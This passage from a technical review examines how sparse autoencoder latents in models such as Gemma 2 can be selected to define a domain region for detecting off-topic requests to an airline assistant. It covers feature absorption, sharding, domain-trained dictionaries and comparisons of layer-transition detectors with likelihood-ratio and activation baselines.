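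| Absorbed | (s + h)/√2 at 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the latent for "starts with S" must not fire on "short", or the reconstruction would contain s twice. The encoder can prevent this with weights s − h, which give an output of 1 on s and 0 on s + h. The latent's decoder direction is still s, so it looks like a perfect "starts with S" latent, but its half-space boundary is tilted so that "short" falls on the inactive side.

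Chanin and colleagues first reproduced this with artificial data. They placed four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, latent 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and latent 1 learned a mixture of the two directions. The other two latents remained correct.

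Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B with a spelling task, which has unambiguous answers. The prompt gives a few words with their first letters, then asks for the first letter of another word. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier fitted to labelled activations, to detect each letter at that word, and compared the probe with the SAE latent that best matched it.

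In one dictionary at layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 means perfect precision and sensitivity. But it does not fire on "short", a word that the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on variants such as "SHORT". Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. That is about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

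To test whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero and measured how far the model's preference for the correct letter fell. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on "short". The effect disappeared after they removed the part of the latent's direction along the probe. The model was therefore getting the first letter from a latent that anyone reading its activating passages would label "short".

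Their absorption rate is the share of words that the probe classifies correctly but for which no main letter latent fires and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, clearly dominates the effect on spelling. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope dictionaries and some they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent still fires weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has already moved the letter information to another token.

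Spelling is very different from airline business, but later work still uses the spelling task, and *Tree SAE* (2026) measures absorption with it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the test to families of related concepts and also measures partial absorption. The argument from the sparsity penalty, however, applies to any hierarchy, and domains contain many hierarchies, such as tax questions that include all questions about VAT.

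The effect of absorption depends on how the operator draws the boundary. If the airline blocks a list of latents that includes the one for tax, a VAT question can pass because only the VAT latent fires. If the airline instead lists the latents it allows, the VAT question fails because the VAT latent is not on the list. But absorption within the domain then causes false alarms. If a latent for ski bags has absorbed "baggage" and the sample used to build the list included nobody travelling with skis, a question about ski bags will fail even though the baggage latent is allowed.

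### Dominant latents and duplicated directions

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that researchers should judge a dictionary as a whole. Their ideal is an "atomic interpretable unit basis", in which concepts and latents correspond one to one. No latent should go unused, and few should fire on any one input. They tested more than 600 SAEs against these requirements, most of them on models with 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

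They begin with a weakness in yes-or-no label tests. Suppose a latent fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and is active on only about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of passages may contain neither. The label "Socrates" then gets a perfect score, because predicting that the latent does not fire is always correct. An airline that forbade this latent to exclude philosophy would also flag every customer flying to Los Angeles. Korznikov and colleagues avoid this failure by drawing half their test passages from those where the latent fires, but a yes-or-no test still ignores how strongly it fires.

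Zhang and Wang test a latent's label with a ranking task. They sort the latent's activations into low, medium and high, take a passage from each group, and have a language model put the three passages in order using only the label. Guessing gets the order right one time in six. In a controlled test, they gave each of 80 artificial latents a correct label and one that reversed medium and high activations. The ranking task scored the correct label higher in all 80 cases, while yes-or-no methods did so in at most 22.

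They also ask whether the most influential latents are the clearest. A latent's *dominance* on an input is its share of the total activation:

```
ρ_i(x) = |z_i(x)| / Σ_j |z_j(x)|
```

The most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8% of rankings correct, slightly below the 64.1% for the rest. The gap was larger for some architectures, such as TopK (about 59% against 64%). JumpReLU, the type used in Gemma Scope, showed no significant gap, though Zhang and Wang suspect that their JumpReLU dictionaries had too many active latents for a fair comparison.

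A difference of 2.3 points is small, and ranking errors do not necessarily mean that a latent has several meanings. For example, a latent could respond only to tax but fire more strongly when the wording is formal, which a label that mentions only tax would not predict. Zhang and Wang therefore also trained 210 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, without using a language model as judge. Dominant latents were again less likely to respond to only one concept. This would harm a gate most if its score favours strong latents, as Shaheen and Mendelson's does, although their filter for common latents may remove some of the dominant ones.

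Dominant latents also have more near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang count two latents as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

Some of these pairs write nearly the same thing into the residual stream but fire in different contexts. Zhang and Wang call this *feature sharding*. In a TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M, latent 41902 fires on "the" and latent 46571 on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. In one sample they fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only seven times together. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations where neither latent was active, the effects on the output were very similar. About a fifth of all pairs with closely aligned directions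 fired at largely separate positions.

Sharding affects a boundary in much the same way as absorption. If "refund" is split between one latent for complaints and another for questions, an allowed set built from a sample of only complaints will reject questions about refunds. If an operator blocks only one shard of a forbidden concept, the other can still fire.

### Dictionaries trained on untrained models

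A high average label score might not be evidence that a dictionary captures anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then labelled 100 latents from each SAE.

In the larger models, latents from the random copies had label scores close to those from the trained model. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and label scores fell nearly to chance. The scores therefore depend on regularities in the text that reach the SAE, but the model need not have learned anything from them.

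One possible explanation is that random layers preserve the sparse structure of their input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is a sparse vector of coefficients. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse coefficients, so an SAE can still find the structure. Heap and colleagues use small artificial networks to show that this explanation is plausible. Their results also suggest that random layers can make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

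Some evidence does distinguish trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues' label scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and in their own results the gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models. They also cite work in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. In their own experiments, latents from the random copies tended to fire on one token or a few, while those from the trained models fired on a wider variety of tokens in later layers, which they take as a rough sign of more abstract features. They claim only that average label scores fail to show what trained models learn, not that SAEs miss it.

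The difference between these kinds of latents matters more for a domain boundary than the average score does. A region made of single-token latents is little better than a list of permitted words, and it will exclude a baggage question that uses a word for suitcase not covered by those latents. An operator can check for this by counting how many distinct tokens activate each latent.

### Dictionaries with random parts

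Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomized part of the SAE instead. They first tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, where about 20 features were present at a time and some were far more common than others. The trained SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of the four architectures found only 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK found 43%. Nearly all the features found were common ones. If real dictionaries behave the same way, a forbidden subject that is rare in the SAE's training text may have no latent to trigger an alarm.

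The result depends heavily on the set-up. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three of 3,200. BatchTopK is a variant that picks the strongest latents across a batch of inputs. The features also occurred independently of one another, unlike features in real text.

Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions on real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B. The first had a decoder fixed at random directions, and the second had a fixed random encoder. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. With BatchTopK, labels for the soft-frozen latents scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They conclude that current tests are not enough to show that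 an SAE has learned meaningful features, and they present this as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of SAEs.

The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because a soft-frozen latent can still learn a good deal about a feature. Its direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random vector r, but it can be 0.8r + 0.6f, where f is any direction at right angles to r. It then has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have one of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits of 0.9 and 0.95, and scores for classifying text and editing facts fell only moderately, but that experiment did not include label scores.

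A label also describes when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen SAEs have fully trained encoders. The version with a random encoder is the more relevant comparison for drawing a boundary, since most membership tests use only the encoder. Its labels were much worse, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7 on a test where guessing would score 0.5. Training the encoder evidently produces latents that fire on more coherent sets of passages.

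The decoder matters when an operator changes activations. At least 64% of the squared length of a soft-frozen latent's direction lies along its random starting point, so removing that latent also removes much that is unrelated to its label. Even so, soft-frozen SAEs matched fully trained ones at editing facts such as which country a city is in, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. The editing test learns which latents to change for each kind of fact, so several poor directions may combine into a good one. An operator who zeroes a single latent because of its label does not get this benefit.

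## Which learned features belong to a domain?

To define a domain's region, an operator needs a list of the latents that belong to the domain. Researchers make this list by comparing how often each latent fires inside and outside the domain, removing the latents that fire everywhere, and filtering the rest by label. Some also alter latents to see which ones affect the model's behavior in the domain.

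These methods mostly find latents that distinguish a domain from others. A list of these latents is too narrow to be an allowed set, but it can serve as a blocklist for a forbidden subject or as evidence that a message is about the intended subject.

### Comparing firing rates

Suppose a refund latent fires in 4% of an airline's messages and 0.1% of other text, while a comma latent fires in 70% and 68%. The ratio is 40 for the refund latent and about 1 for the comma latent, so only the refund latent goes on the list of domain features.

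Ratios are unreliable for rare latents. In a sample that is half airline messages and half other text, a latent unrelated to airlines that fires in four texts has a 1 in 16 chance of firing only in airline messages. Out of 1,000 such latents, about 60 would look perfectly specific to airlines. If each fired in ten texts, only about one would. Requiring a minimum number of firings therefore removes most of the flukes, but it also removes real airline latents that are rare.

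The choice of comparison text also affects which latents seem specific to the airline domain. Latents for politeness and complaints seem specific to it when the comparison text is encyclopaedia articles, and the refund latent no longer stands out when the comparison text is messages to a hotel.

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, selected biology latents from two Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 65,000 latents each. Their domain text was a biology textbook. They compared it with textbooks on world history and geology, so that latents for textbook prose in general would not count as biology. The selection had four steps:

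1. Drop latents that fire in less than 0.05% of the biology text or have very little total activation there, then drop the least frequent 20% in each layer.
2. Rank the rest, mainly by how much more they fire on biology than on the other two books and by how far their firings concentrate in particular chapters or sections. Keep the top 30,000.
3. Discard latents that have no label, or whose label describes only the surface form of the text.
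4. Give an automated judge the label, example sentences from all three books and the relevant chapter titles. The judge decides whether the concept is visible in the biology sentences, whether it belongs to that part of biology, and whether it fits there better than in the comparison text.

The shortlist of 30,000 is nearly a quarter of the two dictionaries, so much of the selection is left to the last two steps. Example sentences help the judge because labels can be misleading. Later in the project, Winnicki and colleagues found a latent labelled "yellow" that often fired together with one for national parks. Most of the sentences on which both fired were about Yellowstone.

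The paper then linked latents that fired in the same sentences. Links between latents from the same chapter carried 87% of the total weight, which suggests that the selected latents follow the organisation of the subject. But some of this agreement comes from the selection method, which favoured latents that fire mostly in particular chapters and used a judge that saw the chapter titles. The paper doesn't give the same figure for the unfiltered dictionaries. It also doesn't report how many latents the judge kept, or test whether those latents affect the model's answers about biology.

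A strict comparison also discards latents the domain needs. Biology and geology both deal with fossils and carbon, so latents for these may not count as distinctive of biology, even though a biology tutor would need them.

### Testing latents causally

A latent can fire on a domain without affecting what the model does there. Wong and colleagues kept latents that fired in every sentence of a language, removed those that also fired on random tokens, and then tested whether the few that remained had any effect.

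They first checked selectivity in Llama 3.1 8B with English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese. Except in English, the strongest latent for each language fired strongly on that language and hardly at all on the other four. They then removed the directions of the top two latents at a given layer from the model's activations:

```
x' = x − (u·x) u        u = the latent's direction, with length 1
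```

The model became clearly worse at predicting text in the target language, while the effect on other languages was negligible. The damage was generally greater in later layers.

Removing a latent's direction from an activation can remove more than the latent's contribution. In the planar example with A = (1, 0) and B = (−0.5, 0.87), removing direction A from an activation at B changes it to (0, 0.87), although latent A was not active there. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses the direction, which is slightly weaker than showing that it uses the latent. The difference is less worrying because the damage was confined to one language.

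English was the exception, with the fewest selected latents. The strongest of them barely fired, and removing them changed almost nothing. Wong and colleagues suggest that information about English is mixed up with general concepts and spread over many latents because English dominates the training of such models. A subject that is very common in the training text, such as ordinary customer service, might likewise have few latents of its own. A list of distinctive latents would then miss most of what the model does in that domain.

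Latents for a language are also easier to identify than latents for a subject, partly because a Portuguese latent can fire on every Portuguese sentence. Airline messages may be about baggage, seats or refunds, and there may be no airline-specific latent that fires on all of them. Wong and colleagues got stable results when they required a latent to fire in at least 80% of sentences, a threshold that a baggage latent firing in 10% of messages would fail. Random tokens are also a weak comparison for finding subject latents, because a latent that fires on any coherent English prose would pass the filter.

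Latents can also be selected by their causal effects. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used Pythia-70M to classify short biographies as those of professors or nurses. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They ranked latents by how much each contributed to the use of gender, zeroed up to 200 of the highest-ranked, and chose the number that gave the best results for profession. With dictionaries adapted to biographies, they report a 12.5% increase in accuracy for the group on which the classifier did worst. The ranking needed no labels for the latents, but it needed biographies in which gender and profession were independent. An airline would likewise need examples that separate the unwanted subject from what usually accompanies it.

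### Do a domain's latents lie near one another?

If the directions of a domain's latents formed a cluster, an operator could start with a few known members and find the rest among their neighbours. These might include latents that a small sample missed, such as the one for Sunday flights.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for such clusters in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which latents fired in the same block of 256 tokens. They then grouped the latents using only these records, not the latents' directions. Of the co-occurrence measures they tried, the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, worked best. Two latents that each fire in 10% of blocks, and together in 6%, have a phi of 0.56.

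With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose, and each contained roughly half the dictionary. With three groups, the prose latents split into one group for dialogue and short messages and another for scientific papers.

Li and colleagues then tested whether these groups also differed in direction. They grouped the latents a second time by the cosine similarities between their directions, and the two groupings agreed 954 standard deviations more than they did with shuffled labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a latent's group from its direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher than with random directions.

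These numbers rule out chance but do not measure how cleanly the groups separate, since with 16,000 latents even a modest tendency would be many standard deviations from chance. Part of the relation is also expected, because latents with similar directions often have similar encoder weights and so tend to fire on similar text. Half a dictionary is also far too coarse for a customer-service gate, which has to separate airline questions from tax questions within English prose.

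Features can also be close together for reasons unrelated to meaning. Li and colleagues compared pairs of words, such as countries and their capitals, in the model's first layer and found that word length was the largest source of variation in the differences.

More recent maps of narrower subjects use other kinds of distance. The distances that Winnicki and colleagues report for biology depend on which latents fire together. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) arranges 36,864 latents from the small open model SmolLM2 by the similarity of their labels, and reports clusters for punctuation and for programming symbols. A language model wrote those labels, so the clusters partly reflect its wording. Neither map shows that the directions for a subject as narrow as biology lie close together. Neighbours of known domain latents are therefore worth considering,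 but an operator should check them before adding them to a list.

### What a general dictionary leaves out

No selection method can find a latent that the dictionary lacks. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough, but a dictionary with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

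A simple check is to compare how well the dictionary reconstructs activations from the domain and from general text, usually by the share of variance explained, where 1 means perfect reconstruction. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B on educational web pages. It explained 0.72 of the variance on similar text, 0.69 on United Nations debates, 0.57 on chemistry and 0.46 on Russian. If an operator with Russian-speaking customers used this dictionary to define a region, its latents would explain less than half of the variance in activations from those customers' messages.

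It matters what the missing part consists of. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the reconstruction error, which they call "dark matter", into two parts:

```
error(x)     = x − x̂
linear part    = B x                 B = the matrix that best predicts the error from x
nonlinear part = error(x) − B x
```

A missing latent can produce linear error. Suppose the model represents income tax along a direction f that is at right angles to every direction in the dictionary. If an activation x contains f at strength s, the dictionary leaves out exactly s·f, which equals (f·x)f, a linear function of x.

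A threshold produces nonlinear error, which no matrix can reproduce. If a latent fires only above 1, a feature at strength 0.9 leaves an error of 0.9, while one at strength 1.1 may leave none.

Engels and colleagues tested dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The linear part accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted a curve to the unexplained variance as the number of latents W grows:

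```
unexplained share ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 W^(−0.317)
```

The nonlinear part stayed near 0.122 at every size. From these values one can work out how the error divides, as a share of the variance in the activations:

| Latents | Error that shrinks with size | Other linear error | Nonlinear error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 31.1% |
| 1,048,576 | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 21.9% |
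| No limit | 0% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 18.6% |

Engels and colleagues attribute the shrinking part to features that larger dictionaries eventually learn. The last row assumes that the trend continues beyond the dictionaries they tested. If it does, even an enormous dictionary of this kind would leave nearly a fifth of the variance unexplained. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so if a small dictionary reconstructs a token poorly, a larger one is unlikely to fix it.

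The nonlinear part of the error looks less like a collection of missing latents than the linear part does. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part separately, the one for nonlinear error reconstructed its target less well and its latents were less interpretable. Choosing the latents' values with a slower search instead of the encoder reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, so poor encoding does not explain most of it. The model still uses the nonlinear part, since leaving out either part made the model's predictions worse roughly in proportion to that part's size.

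### Training on the domain

If missing latents cause much of the error, training the whole dictionary on the domain should reduce it. O'Neill and colleagues did this for medicine, training JumpReLU dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B with about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or about 50 million tokens. Their dictionaries explained 15–20% more variance on medical text than Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same size, at every level of sparsity they compared. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions also degraded its predictions less.

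They found latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the inner ear. Their examples from Gemma Scope included latents for "often", for forms of "get" and for the articles "a" and "an". Both sets are selected examples with high label scores. They differ in how closely their latents relate to medicine, which matters to someone who wants an alarm explained.

Less of the medical dictionaries' error was linearly predictable, as one would expect if they had learned features that Gemma Scope lacks. But O'Neill and colleagues go too far in concluding that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn every feature a domain needs. They also report a higher nonlinear error, which they define as a share of the variance in the activations, not of the error, so taken literally, the nonlinear error grew.

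About 94% of their examples came from a single collection of entrance-exam questions, and they put all the material into a uniform format. The main text doesn't describe a held-out test set or any test on other kinds of medical writing. Some of the gain may therefore come from fitting exam questions, which are quite unlike a patient's message.

Muhamed and colleagues found direct evidence of this risk. They started with a general dictionary of 16,384 latents for the original Gemma 2B and a sample of 9,200 tokens from physics papers. They used the sample to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from general web text, then continued training the dictionary on the retrieved text. When they instead trained repeatedly on the small sample, results improved on other physics papers but got worse on physics questions written as instructions, because the dictionary had fitted the form of the papers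 as well as their content.

Retrieving text by similarity of meaning worked best, with or without a second ranking by the SAE's own training loss. Keyword matching worked reasonably well for physics papers but poorly for the instructions. The specialised dictionary's latents also promoted more of the rare words in physics papers than those of a dictionary trained further on general text. An airline with a few hundred messages could use the same retrieval approach to build a larger and more varied training set.

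Even within a domain, ordinary training favours common concepts, because it minimises the average loss. Muhamed and colleagues tried a *tilted* loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples:

```
L(t) = (1/t) · log( average of e^(t·L_i) )        L_i = loss on example i
```

For four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2. The tilted loss is about 3.7 at t = 1 and approaches 5, the largest loss, as t increases. Muhamed and colleagues report that training with the tilted loss improves the detection of rare concepts but gives less precise control over individual concepts. It would therefore be better suited to flagging rare concepts than to intervening on them.

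### What a domain dictionary has no latents for

A gate that uses a dictionary trained only on medical text may fail to reject questions about other subjects. If someone asks the assistant about income tax, the dictionary may have no tax latent to fire. Because every latent was learned from medical text, an operator might reasonably allow them all, and the allowed-set test would then accept any activation.

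Koriagin and colleagues measured how much specialising an SAE to one domain worsens its performance outside that domain. They compared several ways of adapting their Qwen dictionary to United Nations debates. One method leaves the dictionary unchanged and adds a second, much smaller SAE, which reads the same activation x and is trained to predict the first SAE's error. The two outputs are added.

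| Dictionary | Variance explained, general text | Active latents, general text | Variance explained, UN debates | Active latents, UN debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.719 | 50 | 0.693 | 56 |
| General, with all latents retrained on debates | 0.515 | 81 | 0.850 | 50 |
| General, with 1,024 extra latents trained on debates | 0.716 | 52 | 0.774 | 64 |
| General, plus a second SAE of 1,024 latents | 0.719 | 50 | 0.774 | 61 |

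Full retraining described the debates far better than the other methods did, but it described all other text far worse. On general text, more latents fired, yet they reconstructed less of the activation. A detector could use both changes, but the latents' labels would not explain why it flagged a text, because those labels would be derived from medical text. A question about limits on pension contributions, for example, might activate a latent labelled "dosage limits".

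The second SAE achieves only about half of the improvement on debates, but it leaves the general dictionary unchanged. It has no constant term in its decoder, so it adds nothing when none of its latents fire. Koriagin and colleagues also fine-tuned the original dictionary on various mixtures of general and domain text, and none matched this balance. Adding second SAEs for chemistry, Russian and the debates at the same time lowered the variance explained on general text only from 0.719 to 0.715.

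The second SAE is also useful for drawing a region because its 1,024 latents are close to a ready-made list of domain latents. About five of them fire on a typical token of the debates, and almost none fire on general text. The first dictionary's latents can still be used to identify text on other subjects. The second SAE's list is incomplete because it learns only what the first one missed, and the first may already have a latent for treaties, for example. General web text is also easy to distinguish from UN debates. A speech in a national parliament might activate many of the same latents, so an operator would have to test similar subjects before relying on the list.

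## How well do these regions detect out-of-domain text?

A detector trained only on in-domain text can use SAE latents to tell one news topic from another fairly well. It does much worse when the domain covers many unrelated tasks, and it is unclear how much of its success comes from the SAE. Much of the evidence comes from Shaheen and Mendelson's layer-transition detector.

### The layer-transition detector

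Shaheen and Mendelson tested their method on Gemma-2 2B and 9B, using a ready-made dictionary of about 16,000 latents for each layer, without changing either model. The method takes a text's ten strongest latents at one layer and its ten strongest at the next, and scores how typical that sequence is in the domain.

For any one text, the detector keeps only ten latents in each of the 2B model's 26 layers, or 260 in total. A set of dictionaries of this size for the model has 425,984 latents, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). In their appendix, Shaheen and Mendelson set the cut-off for discarding common latents at a density of 0.1. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses the same threshold, calling a latent dense if it is active more than 10% of the time.

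Shaheen and Mendelson first checked whether texts from one domain share latents. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of latents two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Two texts with ten latents each, five of them shared, have a similarity of 5/15, or 0.33. For news articles on the same topic, similarity was low in the early layers, rose in the middle ones (roughly 6 to 18) and fell again in the later ones, where the latents became more specific to each article. The shared latents may not be specific to the topic, however, because latents for news prose in general would also produce high similarity.

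They tested specificity by recording which latents, pairs or triples occurred in the in-domain texts and checking how many of a new text's were on record. These are the averages over 12 pairings of domain and outside text:

| What the record contains | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Single latents | 0.84 | 45% |
| Pairs from adjacent layers | 0.92 | 39% |
| Triples from three consecutive layers | 0.91 | 41% |

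Shaheen and Mendelson conclude that transitions between layers carry information about the domain that static sets lack. But a transition here only means that two latents were among the top ten for the same text at adjacent layers. Pairs from a single layer would also record which latents occur together, and Shaheen and Mendelson don't test them. The gain could therefore come mostly from using pairs, whether or not they span two layers.

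The main version of the detector, which uses transition probabilities, averaged an AUROC of 0.92 and an FPR95 of 37% over four news topics. A recurrent neural network and hierarchical temporal memory, both more elaborate sequence models, did slightly worse, with AUROCs of 0.910 and 0.912.

### Distant and similar text

The comparison method is a *likelihood ratio*. The operator fine-tunes a copy of the language model on in-domain text, then divides the probability the copy assigns to a message by the probability the original assigns to it. Like the latent detector, this method needs no out-of-domain examples, but it requires training and running a second model.

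In the first set of tests the domain was a collection of newsgroup posts. Each cell gives AUROC and FPR95:

| Outside text | Latents, 2B | Latents, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews) | 0.978, 11% | 0.987, 7% | 0.999, 0.3% |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 0.970, 20% | 0.976, 16% | 0.999, 0.3% |
| RTE (pairs of short passages) | 0.985, 3% | 0.988, 5% | 0.999, 0.2% |
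| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.917, 62% | 0.954, 34% | 0.998, 0.7% |

The likelihood ratio performs best in every row. The results on SST-2 and IMDB suggest that the latent detector partly responds to the form of a text. Both sets contain film reviews, a subject equally foreign to the newsgroups, but false alarms on the 2B model are more than five times as common on IMDB, where the reviews are full-length, as newsgroup posts often are. Some of the latent detector's success on the other sets may therefore come from their short texts.

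The second set of tests used inside and outside texts from the same dataset, so that they differ in subject but not much in form:

| Domain and outside text | Latents, 2B | Latents, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews: one news topic against three others (mean of four runs) | 0.92, 36% | 0.85, 47% | 0.77, 73% | 0.75, 75% |
| ROSTD: 13 kinds of request against others | 0.95, 18% | 0.94, 21% | 0.97, 17% | 0.95, 26% |
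| SNIPS: music, books and films against weather and restaurants | 0.97, 15% | 0.90, 32% | 0.97, 15% | 0.98, 9% |
| CLINC150: 150 kinds of request against others | 0.74, 83% | 0.84, 48% | 0.87, 56% | 0.85, 64% |

The latent detector is clearly better on AGNews, probably because news articles share a style. Fine-tuning on business news would then make all news more probable, so the ratio would barely separate the topics. Newsgroup posts have their own format, which would explain why the ratio does so well on them.

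Even on AGNews, FPR95 varied widely around the average. For the 2B model, it was 3% with business news as the domain, but between 41% and 51% with the other three topics.

The larger model had a higher AUROC on all four distant sets and on CLINC150, but a lower one on every AGNews topic, on ROSTD and on SNIPS, where false alarms doubled. Shaheen and Mendelson don't explain why the larger model often did worse. A dictionary of the same size may describe a larger model more coarsely. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) describes a public set of dictionaries for the 9B model with 16,384 latents in each of its 42 layers, so the larger model has more dictionaries, but each is no larger than the smaller model's. The CLINC150 result counts against this explanation, because coarse latents should do the most harm on a test with such narrow categories.

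### A domain with 150 tasks

On CLINC150, catching 95% of the out-of-domain requests with the 2B model meant rejecting 83% of the valid ones. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to latents so coarse that different intents activate overlapping sets of them.

That explanation fits the test imperfectly. All 150 intents together formed the domain, so the detector had to separate them from requests that matched none of them, not from each other. The breadth of the domain may matter more. The intents range from banking to mechanical instructions, so most latents for everyday requests appear somewhere in the sample, and few pairs of them look unusual. A finer dictionary would help if a valid request and an invalid one shared a coarse latent, such as one for bank accounts, but it would help less if the invalid request combined familiar subjects in a new way.

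Fitting the detector to the banking intents alone would help distinguish the two explanations. If it then reliably rejected everything else, breadth was the problem, but if it still accepted out-of-domain questions about money, the latents were too coarse.

The number of latents per layer isn't the only limit, because the 9B model reached an AUROC of 0.84 with dictionaries that were no larger. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to the model's greater capacity. They also point to the 2B model's area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many flagged requests really are out of domain. They report 0.013, against 0.63 to 0.73 for the other three detectors. A detector with an AUROC of 0.74 seems unlikely to score so low on the same requests, so this number may be a mistake.

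### Stories on the boundary

The detector fitted to business news accepted technology companies' earnings reports. A detector fitted to science and technology news likewise accepted business stories about Microsoft's instant-messaging software and an upgrade to a mobile phone company's data network.

Shaheen and Mendelson also looked up the labels of the latents behind these decisions. In a story about the computer maker Gateway's quarterly loss, one of the top pairs was a latent for business acquisitions followed by a latent for events and metrics in financial contexts. They take such labels as evidence that the detector tracks meaning rather than superficial cues.

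The labels are weaker evidence than they look, because Shaheen and Mendelson list the pairs that add most to the anomaly score. These are the most unusual pairs in the text, so they counted against accepting it. The list doesn't show which of the roughly 2,500 other pairs made the story look like business news. In the Microsoft example, both listed pairs ended in a latent labelled "terms related to electron interactions and superconductivity", which is unrelated to messaging. The same list would be more useful for a rejected message, because an operator would want to see the most unusual pairs.

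### Would plain activations do as well?

Shaheen and Mendelson support their use of an SAE with one experiment in which they removed it. They passed the hierarchical temporal memory only the indices of the 32 strongest entries of the raw activations at each layer. The average AUROC over the AGNews topics was 0.753, against 0.912 with SAE latents. The latent version kept only ten latents per layer, but this difference hardly matters, since it still scored 0.906 with 32.

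Raw entries are a weak baseline, however. Superposition spreads each feature over many entries, so a list of the largest ones loses most of the information. In the planar example, B = (−0.5, 0.87) and A + B = (0.5, 0.87) have the same largest entry, so a list of one entry cannot distinguish them, even though the full vectors are far apart. The experiment shows that keeping only the top few units works better for latents than for neurons. The full activations still contain all the information in the latents, because the encoder computes the latents from them. A fairer comparison would score the activations with a method designed for dense vectors.

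Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, but they were looking for unsafe content rather than a change of subject. They fitted detectors to about 206,000 safe examples per model and tested them on harmful requests, hate speech and adversarial attacks. Every detector read the activation at the last token of the model's response.

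Their simplest SAE method clusters the safe examples by their latents, keeps only the latents that fire most often, and measures an input's distance to the nearest cluster centre. A single mean can best match a pattern of latents that never occurs, and using several centres avoids this problem.

These are the average AUROCs over five models with 8 to 26 billion parameters:

| Detector | Input | AUROC |
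|---|---|---|
| Distance to a cluster centre | Activations | 0.692 |
| Distance to a cluster centre | All latents | 0.806 |
| Distance to a cluster centre | Most frequent latents | 0.904 |
| Reconstruction error, with an SAE adapted to each cluster | Latents chosen by training | 0.909 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations | 0.893 |
| Gaussian mixture | Activations | 0.903 |

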